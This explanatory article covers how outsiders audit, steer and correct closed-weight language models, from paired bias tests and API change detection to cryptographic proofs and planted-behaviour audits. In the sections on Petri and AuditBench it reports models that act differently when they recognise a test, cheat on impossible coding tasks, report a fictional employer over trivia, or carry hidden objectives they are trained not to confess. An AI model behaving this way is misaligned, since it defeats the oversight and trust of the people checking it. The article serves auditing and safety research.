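# Auditing, steering and correcting AI models that someone else owns

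## Who the outsider is and what a closed model exposes

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that a company sets during training. Some companies publish their weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run, inspect or retrain the model. The companies behind most leading models keep theirs private and sell access to the model's output, either through an app such as ChatGPT or through an API, the interface that a customer's software uses to send requests to a hosted model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the term "closed-weight" for models that people can reach only this way.

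A model's owner is the company that holds its weights and decides how to train and serve it. Everyone else is an outsider, including customers who pay the owner a lot.

In a hypothetical case, a charity runs an online assistant that it built on a closed model to answer questions about welfare benefits. The government has raised the income limit for one benefit, but the assistant still gives the old figure. A woman whose income falls between the old and new limits asks whether she can claim the benefit. The assistant tells her she earns too much, so she never applies.

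The most likely cause is the age of the training data. OpenAI's product page *GPT-6 Astra* gives a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026 for the model, which was released in September 2026. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* gives a cutoff of January 2026 for Anthropic's model of that name, released in June. A limit that changed in July is too recent for either model to have learned. A model could still get an earlier change wrong, because years of web pages with the old figure may outweigh a few months of pages with the new one. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that a model may be more up to date on some tasks than on others, which a single published cutoff date can hide.

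### Six kinds of outsider

The charity is a customer. It pays for the API, writes the assistant's instructions and is accountable to the people it advises, so it wants its own service to give the right figure soon and at low cost. The woman is a user. She wants a correct answer, has no contract with the owner and may not know which model the charity uses. Her children are affected persons, because they lose money over an answer they never saw. They may want an explanation, compensation or some assurance that the next family will fare better.

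Researchers want to know whether the same mistake extends to other benefits, other countries and other models. They also want to publish what they find, which owners do not always welcome.

Cen and Alur call an auditor "external" if the organisation under audit pays for the audit, and "third-party" if it does not. Regulators, journalists and non-profits can all be third-party auditors. An external auditor gets whatever access the contract grants. A journalist may audit a company without telling it, and then has little more access than an ordinary customer. A regulator wants to know whether the owner or the charity has broken a rule, and can demand to see as much as the law in its jurisdiction allows.

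### Auditing, steering and correcting

These outsiders pursue three aims that people often confuse. An audit examines a model to learn how it behaves or whether it meets a standard. The charity could ask its assistant about fifty benefits and compare the answers with the official figures. This would show how many answers were wrong without changing the model.

Steering means changing the model's outputs in one's own use of it. If the charity writes the new income limit into its assistant's instructions, its users may start to get the right figure. This doesn't help a second charity that built its assistant on the same model, or someone who asks the question in the owner's own app.

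Correcting the model means changing the model or the service so that every user gets the new behaviour, and only the owner can do this directly. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI repaired a fault in the way two of its models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, took in images. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the repair improved results on visual tasks for API customers, and the company advised those who work with images to rerun their tests. An owner can also make a correction without changing the weights. In the safety document for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reported that the model had become worse in some respects at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm. The company largely dealt with this by editing the instructions for its own app, claude.ai, while it worked on the training of future models. That edit helped people who use claude.ai, but businesses that use the model through the API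 write their own instructions and would have had to make their own repairs.

The distinction matters when someone reports success. A charity that has steered its assistant to the right answer has good reason to be pleased, but it has not fixed the model. An auditor who proves that the model gives the wrong limit has fixed neither the model nor the assistant's answer.

### The path of one request

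Work on the system that answers the woman's question begins months before she types it, when the owner gathers the training data. Outsiders see the cutoff date and whatever else the owner chooses to publish. They cannot change the data behind an existing model, though they can change public web pages that may feed a later one. Even seeing all the data would not tell them how the model behaves. Cen and Alur explain that the same data can produce many different models, depending on the developer's other training choices.

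An outsider sees only the name of a version, not the weights that training produced, and can choose only among the versions on sale. The owner decides how long each version stays available. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster retirement, and it will shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026. The owner can also change the model behind some names. OpenAI regularly does this with "chat-latest", so a customer who uses that label can get a new model without changing any code.

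A few customers can change a model's weights indirectly through hosted fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose. The customer supplies examples, the owner runs the training on its own servers, and the customer gets a private variant while everyone else keeps the original. OpenAI is phasing out its self-serve fine-tuning. In May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never used the service, and from 6 January 2027 existing customers will not be able to start new training jobs.

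At the next stage the owner can add instructions or intervene in other ways, and outsiders know only what it discloses. Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026 with a safeguard designed to weaken its answers to requests about building frontier AI models. According to the system card (the safety document that Anthropic publishes with a model), quoted by the blogger Willison (2026), Anthropic could modify the prompt, apply a light form of fine-tuning, or use steering vectors, which are numbers added to the model's internal computation to push its output in a chosen direction. The user would get a worse answer without being told. Critics found the policy in one paragraph of a 319-page document, according to Goldman (2026) in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Within a day or so of the release,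 Anthropic apologised and decided to make the safeguard visible. A customer who compared answers might have noticed the drop in quality, but would have struggled to tell a deliberate limit from an ordinary weak reply.

The charity, as the customer, controls the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that its software sends with every request. It can read and change every word, and can attach documents such as the current table of income limits. The woman normally sees none of this. Customers have less control in other ways than they used to. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* lists things that a customer of Fable 5.1 cannot do: write the opening words of the model's answer, switch off its reasoning, or force it to use a tool, such as a lookup in a database of benefits. The charity can still ask for the lookup in its instructions.

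The woman's message comes next. She chooses the words, and the charity can log them. The owner also receives them, and Anthropic requires 30 days' data retention as a condition of using Fable 5.1. A charity that handles people's incomes and family circumstances should check this requirement before it signs up.

The model now has all its input. It reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Many current models produce reasoning before the answer, but outsiders see little of that reasoning. Claude's customers can request a summary, but *Refusals and fallback* warns that Anthropic's filters may block a request for the reasoning word for word.

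For each position in the text, the model computes a logit for every token it could write next. A logit is a raw score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over all possible tokens, and T is the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities. In an example with only two possible tokens, the old income limit has a logit of 5 and the new, correct limit has a logit of 3. At a temperature of 1, the old limit has a probability of 88% and the new one 12%. The old limit rises to 98% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 73% at a temperature of 2, but it remains more likely than the new one at any temperature.

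In the sampling step, the service picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process, so the same question can get different answers. In the example, a tester at a temperature of 1 would get the correct limit about one time in eight, and a tester who got it on a single try could conclude that the model had no problem.

Outsiders can no longer see or adjust much of this on several leading models. GPT-6 Astra does not return token probabilities or accept a custom temperature. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells customers to remove these settings for every model in the family when reasoning is on. Customers can turn reasoning off on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not on Astra. On Amazon's cloud service, the temperature of Claude Fable 5 must stay at 1.

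Filters are the last stage the owner controls, though they can also act on the question before the model answers. They are programs, called classifiers, that sort text into categories such as harmless and dangerous. OpenAI's guide describes classifiers for GPT-5.6 that check for cyber and biological misuse while the model writes, sometimes pausing the output for several seconds. When one of Anthropic's classifiers stops a request, the customer gets a refusal, usually labeled with the policy area. According to Anthropic's help pages, API customers can have another Claude model answer instead, and the Claude apps switch models automatically. OpenAI also provides moderation scores for the input and output on request. None of this lets a customer test the filter separately from the model. The categories Anthropic lists concern misuse, so its filters would not stop an honest mistake about an income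 limit.

The finished answer goes first to the charity's software, so the charity can check it, rewrite it or hold it back before the woman sees it.

### Four kinds of access

Black-box access is the ability only to send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as token probabilities. White-box access is full access to the weights, activations and gradients, with the ability to fine-tune the model. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes as it processes text, and gradients measure how the output would shift if a weight or an input changed slightly. The term outside-the-box access comes from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) and covers information about a model, such as its training data, its documentation and the results of the owner's internal tests.

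Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to both crash-testing it and inspecting every component. Outside-the-box access would be like looking at the factory's records. They consider black-box access the minimum for a meaningful audit because it provides evidence about the model people actually use, but they acknowledge that it reveals nothing about the developer's intentions or working practices.

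Definitions of these access categories differ. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes fine-tuning on one's own data as grey-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues reserve fine-tuning for white-box access and close substitutes for it. Charnock and colleagues also define three levels, AL1 to AL3, that combine access to the model with information about it. Their black-box category is wide enough to include an evaluator who queries a model before its release, with the filters off and the full reasoning visible.

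*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" differently, to describe a business that deploys someone else's model and holds the logs, system prompts and document stores, but not the weights. The charity fits that description. By the more common definition, it has black-box access with a few grey signals, such as refusal labels. Its records are still valuable, because a regulator who arrives after a complaint may start with only the inputs and outputs, and would need the charity's help to learn what the woman's request actually contained.

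| Access point | What it lets an outsider do | Kind of access |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Test the model with chosen questions; steer it with instructions and documents | Black-box |
| Token probabilities, where the owner offers them | See how close the model came to a different answer | Grey-box |
| Temperature and other sampling settings, where the owner allows them | Make answers more or less varied | Grey-box |
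| Refusal labels and moderation scores | Learn that a filter acted, or how it rated a text | Grey-box |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Train a private variant for one's own use | Grey-box for Charnock and colleagues, white-box for Casper and colleagues |
| Weights, activations and gradients | Study the computation behind an answer; retrain the model freely | White-box |
| Training data, documentation and internal test results | Trace an error to its source; check the owner's claims; design better tests | Outside-the-box |

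## Auditing a model by asking it questions

An auditor with black-box access sends questions to a model, records the answers and compares them with, for example, an official figure or the model's answer to a slightly different question. Anyone who can buy access can do this, and can ask any owner's model the same questions.

The auditor also needs a rule for deciding when a difference is more than chance. Cen and Alur suggest treating an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a presumption, such as that the model treats two groups alike, and drops it only when the answers would be very unlikely if the presumption were true. They liken this to a legal presumption because it determines who has to produce the evidence. If the law presumes that a model is fair, a regulator must gather enough answers to show otherwise, a job that falls to the owner if the law presumes the opposite.

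### Changing one detail at a time

A paired test sends the same request twice with one attribute changed. Social scientists used the idea long before language models existed. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with almost 5,000 invented CVs. They randomly gave each CV a name common among either white or Black Americans. The CVs with white-sounding names drew about 50% more calls from employers.

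Suppose a letting agency uses a closed model to recommend or reject would-be tenants. A tester writes an application, sends it under one name, then sends it again under another. A model can give different answers to the same question, so the tester repeats this with many applications. A name can also suggest a person's age, class or religion as well as their ethnicity, so the tester uses several names for each ethnic group.

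The number of applications depends on how small a difference the tester wants to detect. Suppose the model recommends 50% of applicants from one group and 45% from the other. The tester first fixes two error rates. The significance level, usually 5%, is the chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist. The power, usually 80%, is the chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size. For two separate groups of queries, the number needed in each group is:

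n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two recommendation rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for a 5% significance level and 80% power. With rates of 50% and 45%, the tester needs about 1,560 queries per group. The formula divides by the square of the gap between the rates, so detecting a gap half as wide takes about four times as many queries.

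Pairing can reduce this number, because it removes the differences between one application and the next. If the model favours the first name in 7.5% of pairs, favours the second in 2.5% and treats both alike in the rest, the gap is still five points, but about 310 pairs are enough to detect it. Pairing no longer reduces the number if the model is so erratic that its two answers differ in half of all pairs. Some audits cannot use pairs. For example, Gender Shades, a 2018 audit of facial analysis software, compared error rates across photographs of different people.

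### Explaining a single answer

A paired test can show that names affect the agency's recommendations in general, but a rejected applicant wants to know what decided her own case. Researchers have developed several methods for investigating this using only queries.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016). LIME makes many copies of one application, removes some details at random from each, and records the model's answer for every copy. It then fits a formula that approximates those answers by adding up a weight for each detail, prioritising a close match on the copies most like the original. A large negative weight on the applicant's postcode suggests that the postcode counted against her. The formula describes the model's behaviour only for applications similar to this one.

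SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee presented in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. It treats each detail as a player and averages the difference the detail makes over every order in which the details could be added. Suppose the model recommends an application 40% of the time when it has neither the income nor the postcode, 70% with the income alone, 30% with the postcode alone and 50% with both. The income adds 30 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its share is 25. The postcode takes away 10 or 20 points, so its share is −15. The two shares add up to the 10-point rise from 40% to 50%. Twenty details have more than a million combinations, so in practice SHAP tests a sample of them.

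A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would have led to a different answer. For example, a rejected applicant might learn that the model would have accepted her if her income were £2,000 higher. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed this in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). The tester searches altered versions of the application for the one closest to the original that the model accepts. The applicant can act on the explanation or dispute it, but several different changes may work equally well and the search may report only one.

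All three methods suit a model that returns a number, but a closed language model often returns only words. A tester can get a number by submitting each altered copy twenty times and counting the recommendations, though a LIME explanation based on 1,000 copies then takes 20,000 queries.

A more serious weakness of LIME and SHAP is that they learn from altered copies, many of which look unlike any real application. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack and colleagues showed how an owner could exploit this. They trained a detector to tell real records from altered ones, then used it to send real records to a model that decided by race and altered ones to a model that used a harmless feature. The combined system discriminated against real people, but the explanations often pointed to the harmless feature. LIME was easier to fool than SHAP. A paired test is harder to detect this way because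 both of its applications can look ordinary.

### Searching for rare failures

Some failures are so rare that a tester may never see one. If a model fails at a rate p, the chance of getting n answers without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/n, so a tester who sees no failures in n answers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 300 clean answers, that limit is about 1%. Showing that the model fails less than once in 100,000 answers takes about 300,000 clean answers. A model that fails once in 100,000 answers has about a 0.3% chance of failing during a 300-question test, but it would fail about ten times a day in a service that handles a million conversations daily.

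The calculation also assumes that the test questions are a random sample of what people really ask. Usually only the owner has those conversations, so outsiders tend to test situations where a model seems likely to go wrong. This can uncover a problem quickly, but it gives no estimate of how often ordinary users run into it.

AI models now do much of the auditing. Anthropic released a tool for this called Petri in October 2025, and has since handed its development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that evaluates AI. Petri uses three models: an auditor, a target and a judge. A person writes a seed instruction, a short description of the situation to test. One built-in seed tests whether the target flatters the ideas of a user in a manic episode.

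The auditor model uses this description to invent the user, write a system prompt and start a conversation with the target. It can give the target imaginary tools, such as an email account, and make up the results when the target uses them. If the target resists, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try another approach. A conversation runs for up to 30 turns by default. The judge model then reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on qualities such as deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes 38 of these scales and more than 170 seeds. The judge has to cite the messages behind each score, so a person can check the worst cases.

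All of this works through an ordinary API. In the first trial, Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models. Some models, acting as office assistants with wide powers, tried to report their fictional employer for wrongdoing even when all it had done was put sugar in candy. Few human testers would have thought to look for this behavior. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) used 181 seeds with two auditors and had three judges score every conversation, which produced 1,086 sets of scores for each target. It cautioned that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models, since their absolute level depends on the choice of seeds.

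Returning to earlier points in a conversation helps to find failures but makes them harder to count. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) switched this feature off so that each audit would yield a single conversation.

Many models can also tell when they are being tested, and may behave better as a result. Anthropic tried to make Petri more realistic by rewriting seeds and adding a filter that sends implausible messages back to the auditor. Together, the changes cut the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of the test by a median of 47.3%. But the more realistic scenarios also surrounded the opportunity to misbehave with routine material, and some targets didn't notice it, which could also lower their scores. Anthropic later added Dish, which runs tests with the system prompt and surrounding software of a real product. Outsiders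 who don't have access to these have to imitate them.

The auditor's instructions can matter as much as the target. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) used Petri to test whether coding models would cheat on impossible tasks. In one pairing of auditor and target, giving the auditor records of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark raised the average cheating score from 1.7 to 6.1. The benchmark's abstract alone produced most of this increase, probably because it described the kind of cheating to look for. In another pairing, giving the auditor a real codebase for inspiration cut the score from 4.8 to 1.3. The targets themselves did not change. The three judges agreed only moderately (0.63 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement).

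A Petri transcript that shows a model lying is much stronger evidence than a low average score. Petri also has practical limits for outsiders. Meridian Labs warns that companies may block accounts that send too many harmful requests. Slater and colleagues had to drop part of their data because GPT-5.6 refused to act as the auditor in some tests of harmful compliance. Researchers also use Petri alongside other tools, as in *AuditBench* (2026), where an investigating agent can read Petri transcripts.

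### Whether users get the model that the auditor tested

An audit describes a service as it was on the day of the test, and the service can change afterwards. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples. In 2025, altered system prompts reached users of Grok on the social network X three times, because of rogue employees or a bad update. The same year, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone identified the faults, which at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

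Resellers may also charge for an expensive model and supply a cheap one. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to leading models, often in countries where the owners don't sell it. They found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers. They tested 24 endpoints (each is one model offered by one service) from three of the services, and 11 failed an identity check. On a medical exam benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own API and about 37% through the three resellers. The identity check is probabilistic, so a failure is evidence of a swap but doesn't prove that anyone intended to deceive.

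Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a general test for such changes. The tester collects answers to the same prompts from the service and from a trusted reference, such as a copy of the model with published weights. For each pair of answers to a prompt, the test counts the positions at which both have the same token. It then calculates:

D = (average match within the reference) + (average match within the service) − 2 × (average match between the two)

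If both sources run the same model, answers from different sources match about as often as answers from the same source, so D is close to zero. To judge whether a larger D is due to chance, the tester can shuffle the source labels on the answers many times and count how often the shuffled data give a D at least as large.

In simulations with 25 passages from Wikipedia and an average of ten answers per passage, the test had a median power of 77.4% to detect changes such as quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save money. Gao and colleagues then tried it on 31 commercial endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 differed from Meta's published weights. Perplexity's versions failed every test, and one was about as far from the original as a different company's model. All of Together AI's versions passed. Gao and colleagues disclose that Liang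 co-founded Together AI, and state that no company saw the results before publication.

An uncooperative provider can defeat this test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) simulated a service that sent only a fifth of requests to a quantised model, and the test then did no better than chance. Text classifiers trained to tell quantised models from the originals were also right only about 50% of the time. Benchmark scores barely differed, with Llama 3 70B scoring 78.17% on a general knowledge test and its quantised version 77.84%. When asked what they were, models revealed at most their family and developer, and a line in the system prompt could usually make them claim to be something else.

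Log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that a model assigns to possible tokens, give a much stronger signal. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025) sent each endpoint the letter "x" every hour and requested one token in reply, along with the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. Log-probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the method compares averages over many requests. In laboratory tests it could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

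The researchers tracked 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. All but three affected models with published weights, and none were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When the researchers asked some of the providers about earlier cases, two declined to give details and two didn't reply. The study is good evidence that hosting companies alter open models without notice, but weaker evidence that owners of closed models alter fixed versions.

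Chauvin and colleagues' 2026 method for detecting changes to a model needs only the model's output, which is useful because only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on a large marketplace returned log-probabilities. The method looks for prompts where two tokens are tied as the most likely to come next, so that at a temperature of zero the model sometimes writes one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, and the model then writes the same token every time. Over 23 days, the method flagged 8 of 53 endpoints as changed. In one case, Together AI's changelog confirmed that the company had redirected a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion.

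In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) check a service's model using the odd preferences that models show when told to choose at random. Their test asks the service to pick from short lists of items such as numbers or colours, repeating each of five questions 50 times, and compares the pattern of choices with that of the official API. They tried it on 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, with each model standing in for every other. For the four models they examined most closely, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time. It can raise false alarms, because a new system prompt or a different output limit can also shift the choices, and the test cannot distinguish these changes from a change of model.

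| Test | What it compares | What the tester needs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing (Gao and colleagues) | Longer answers to the same prompts | A trusted reference with the same settings | Under $1 per audit |
| Log-probability tracking (Chauvin and colleagues) | Probabilities of the first token | Token probabilities | $0.14 a year for hourly checks |
| Tied tokens (Chauvin and colleagues) | The first token, on prompts that produce a tie | A temperature near zero and a visible first token | $2.20 a year for hourly checks |
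| Choices from short lists (Miao and colleagues) | How often each option appears | A trusted reference with the same settings | $0.003 to $0.048 per audit |

Log-probability tracking and the search for tied tokens would not work as designed on GPT-6 Astra, which lacks the features they need. The other two methods remain possible, but for a closed model they can only compare a service's answers with those of the owner's API. They can expose a dishonest reseller or show that the API has changed since an earlier date, but they cannot show that the owner was serving the advertised model to begin with. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) addresses the related question of whether a service applies the amount of reasoning the customer paid for.

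The charity can rely on the simpler method of repeating its check against the official figures every morning. It will then notice a change that affects claimants, whatever the cause.

### Owners who recognise the auditor

Each of these tests can fail if the owner knows which questions come from an auditor. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that checks incoming requests against known benchmarks, sends any matches to the genuine model and sends all other requests to a cheaper one. The detector that Slack and colleagues built works on the same principle.

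Researchers call it fairwashing when an owner makes an unfair model look fair. Aïvodji and colleagues introduced the term in *Fairwashing* (2019) and showed how an owner could do it with a misleading explanation. They trained simple sets of rules to agree with an unfair model on most decisions while scoring better on a measure of fairness. An owner could publish these rules as an explanation of how its model works and keep using the unfair model.

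An auditor might try to prevent this by choosing questions carefully. If a letting agency's model accepts everyone above a certain income, a few questions about incomes near the threshold show where it lies, which determines the model's decisions about everyone else. Godinot and colleagues studied the limits of this strategy in *Under Manipulations, Are Some AI Models Harder to Audit?* (2024). They assume that the owner answers the auditor's questions and may then switch to any other model of the same type that would have given the same answers. The auditor wants to estimate a property such as demographic parity, which holds when the model accepts people from two groups at the same rate.

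They proved that if the owner's type of model is flexible enough to fit any data, no method of choosing questions does better than picking them at random. Such a model can repeat every answer the auditor has seen and behave in any way on the remaining cases, so the auditor can't be sure from one applicant's result how the model will treat the next. They also linked the difficulty of auditing to Rademacher complexity, which measures a type of model's flexibility by how well it can fit random labels. Experiments with models of increasing flexibility supported this.

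The result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to audit large language models with a few well-chosen questions, because these models are extremely flexible. Random questions aren't safe either, because an owner who can change the answers to all other questions after the audit can pass it and then discriminate. An outsider's best defence is to keep asking questions that are hard to recognise as an audit, using ordinary accounts, realistic wording and new questions each time. This is easier for a journalist working unannounced than for an auditor whose account the owner set up.

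### Proofs that keep the weights secret

Cryptography offers a way to hold the owner to one model. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) explains that the owner could use such a proof to show that the model reaches a required level of accuracy or fairness on a given test set, while keeping the weights secret.

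The owner first publishes a commitment, a short code computed from the weights. Nobody can recover the weights from the code, and the owner cannot later find different weights that produce the same code. The auditor then supplies the test questions. The owner runs the model and produces a proof that the committed weights gave these results, and the auditor checks the proof. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the owner also commits to the training data and proves that training on those data produced the weights. Auditors can then request calculations on the data or the weights.

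This is already practical for small models. *ZK-SR117* (2026) reports a fairness audit on 32,768 American mortgage applications from 2022. The system divided them into 32 batches and took less than four seconds to prove each one. Its estimate of the gap between groups was within 0.0029 of the true value. A random number determined which applications were tested, so that a bank could not pick the ones that made its model look fair.

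Proofs take far longer for large language models. According to Chauvin and colleagues, the zkLLM system takes several minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters. At five minutes per answer, one machine would take about 11 days to prove the roughly 3,120 answers in the unpaired letting test, and nearly three years to prove the 300,000 answers needed to rule out a one-in-100,000 failure. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) still describes the computation as prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters.

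That work instead uses secure hardware, a sealed part of a chip that can certify which program it ran. This adds much less overhead. When Cai and colleagues tested it on a small Llama model with 64 simultaneous requests, it reduced throughput by less than 3%. But the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

With either technique, a single audit covers only the answers that came with a proof or certificate. To confirm that users get the same model afterwards, someone must check proofs or certificates for their answers too. Producing these requires the weights, so the owner would have to agree to provide them.

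## What deeper access adds to an audit

Opening a model to auditors is risky for its owner, because weights can leak and documents can reveal trade secrets. How hard outsiders should press for this access depends partly on how much more they would find with it. Two papers from 2024 approached this question differently. Since then, several research groups have tested how much access helps by training faults into models and asking auditors to find them.

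### The argument that black-box access is not enough

Casper and colleagues describe several weaknesses of black-box tests. A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so an auditor has to guess which ones matter. Guessing tends to miss failures that only an unusual input sets off, such as backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear when the input contains a particular trigger. The results also depend on which questions the auditor chooses, and an owner who recognises the questions can cheat.

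An auditor who sees only final answers can't test the model separately from its filters and can't easily learn why the model gave an answer. Black-box explanation methods often misidentify the cause, and a model's own explanation tends not to match how it reached the answer. Not knowing the cause also makes repair harder, since black-box tests mainly support more training on the failed examples, which can leave the underlying problem in place.

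The other half of the argument is that deeper access overcomes these weaknesses. With gradients, an auditor can calculate which changes to an input push the model towards a bad answer, instead of guessing. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by working them out on an open model and then trying them on the closed ones.

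Activations can provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor worries that a model panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect conversations in which the model doesn't pander. White-box access also lets the auditor train a classifier to tell conservative users from liberal ones by the model's activations. If the classifier fails, that is stronger evidence that the model does not adjust its answers to the user's politics.

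Fine-tuning lets an auditor check whether a few training examples bring back a dangerous ability that the owner tried to remove. Outside-the-box access helps the auditor trace a fault to the training data, avoid repeating the owner's tests, and see what the owner did about problems it knew of.

Anyone who holds a model's weights can run every black-box test and others besides, but only evidence can show whether the extra tests find more faults in practice. In 2024, part of that evidence came from image models, where gradients are easier to use than on text. Casper and colleagues also acknowledged that methods for interpreting a model's internals were imperfect, and that nobody had yet done a thorough analysis of a large model.

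### The argument that black-box access is the minimum

Cen and Alur ask which kind of access is essential to an auditor. They compare access to the training data, the training procedure, the model's untrained "skeleton" (its architecture and how its components fit together) and the trained model. Any of these can reveal a problem. Around 2017, for example, Facebook trained its news feed to give an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like", which amplified emotional content, and the company did not detect the problem until 2019. An earlier audit of the training procedure might have made it justify or drop the weighting. But neither the data, the procedure nor the skeleton determines the finished model by itself, so only tests of the trained model show how it behaves.

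Black-box tests are also cheap to repeat, and they let an auditor try situations that haven't happened yet. Cen and Alur would grant more access when the hypothesis test requires it. A New York City law requires a yearly bias audit of software that helps choose job applicants. The law concerns the rates at which the software selects people from different groups, which an auditor can estimate from outputs. An audit of whether a model has "unlearned" someone's data may need more access.

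The two positions are compatible, because a minimum level of access can be necessary without being sufficient. Cen and Alur cite Casper and colleagues in conceding that deeper access may reveal more about how to correct a fault. But Casper and colleagues want deeper access whenever an audit calls for a high level of scrutiny, while Cen and Alur want a specific reason each time, because broader access puts more of the owner's secrets at risk.

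A model's answers in an audit are not guaranteed to match its behaviour in practice if the model can recognise a test and answer differently. Cen and Alur's premise that the match is guaranteed has therefore become less convincing. They contrast models with a company's staff, who can mislead an auditor about how they choose job applicants.

### Searching for planted behaviours

To measure how well an audit works, researchers have to know what it should find. They therefore train a hidden behaviour into a test model and ask auditors who don't know what it is to look for it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues gave four teams of people a model whose hidden objective was to exploit flaws in the scoring systems that owners use in training. Three teams found it, according to *AuditBench*. Four teams and one model are too few to show which tools matter, and a team can't repeat the test once it knows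 the answer.

*AuditBench* makes the exercise repeatable by using an AI agent as the auditor. It planted 14 behaviours in versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. One version flatters every user, another invents citations about AI safety, and another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. Each behaviour appears in four models, for 56 in total. Half of the models learned their behaviour from documents describing it and half from example conversations. All were also trained not to confess to it, some more strongly than others.

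The investigating agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questions a model until it has written 25,000 tokens, then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and succeeds if any of them is right. The researchers tested 13 sets of tools. For each set, they ran the agent 16 times on each model, a total of 896 runs. Every set let the agent hold ordinary conversations and write system prompts.

Three of the extra tools change the format of the input. With prefilling, the agent writes the opening words of the model's answer and the model continues from there. User sampling makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Text completion gives the model raw text to continue, with no conversation format. The agent could use each tool itself, or have a helper model generate many varied inputs, run them all and return the results.

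| What the agent had besides ordinary conversation | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Transcripts and summaries from the auditing tool Petri | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, used by the agent itself | Black-box, with control of the input format | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | Black-box, with control of the input format | 51.6% |
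| User sampling with a helper model | Black-box, with control of the input format | 53.2% |
| Text completion with a helper model | Black-box, with control of the input format | 58.0% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The white-box tools included sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into recognisable features, and the logit lens, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped partway through its computation. They also included activation oracles, which are models trained to describe another model's activations in words. Two other tools used steering vectors to push the model towards honesty or confession.

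These five white-box tools helped on only some of the models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations and had the same weaker training (34.4% against 33.5%). On models with the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points.

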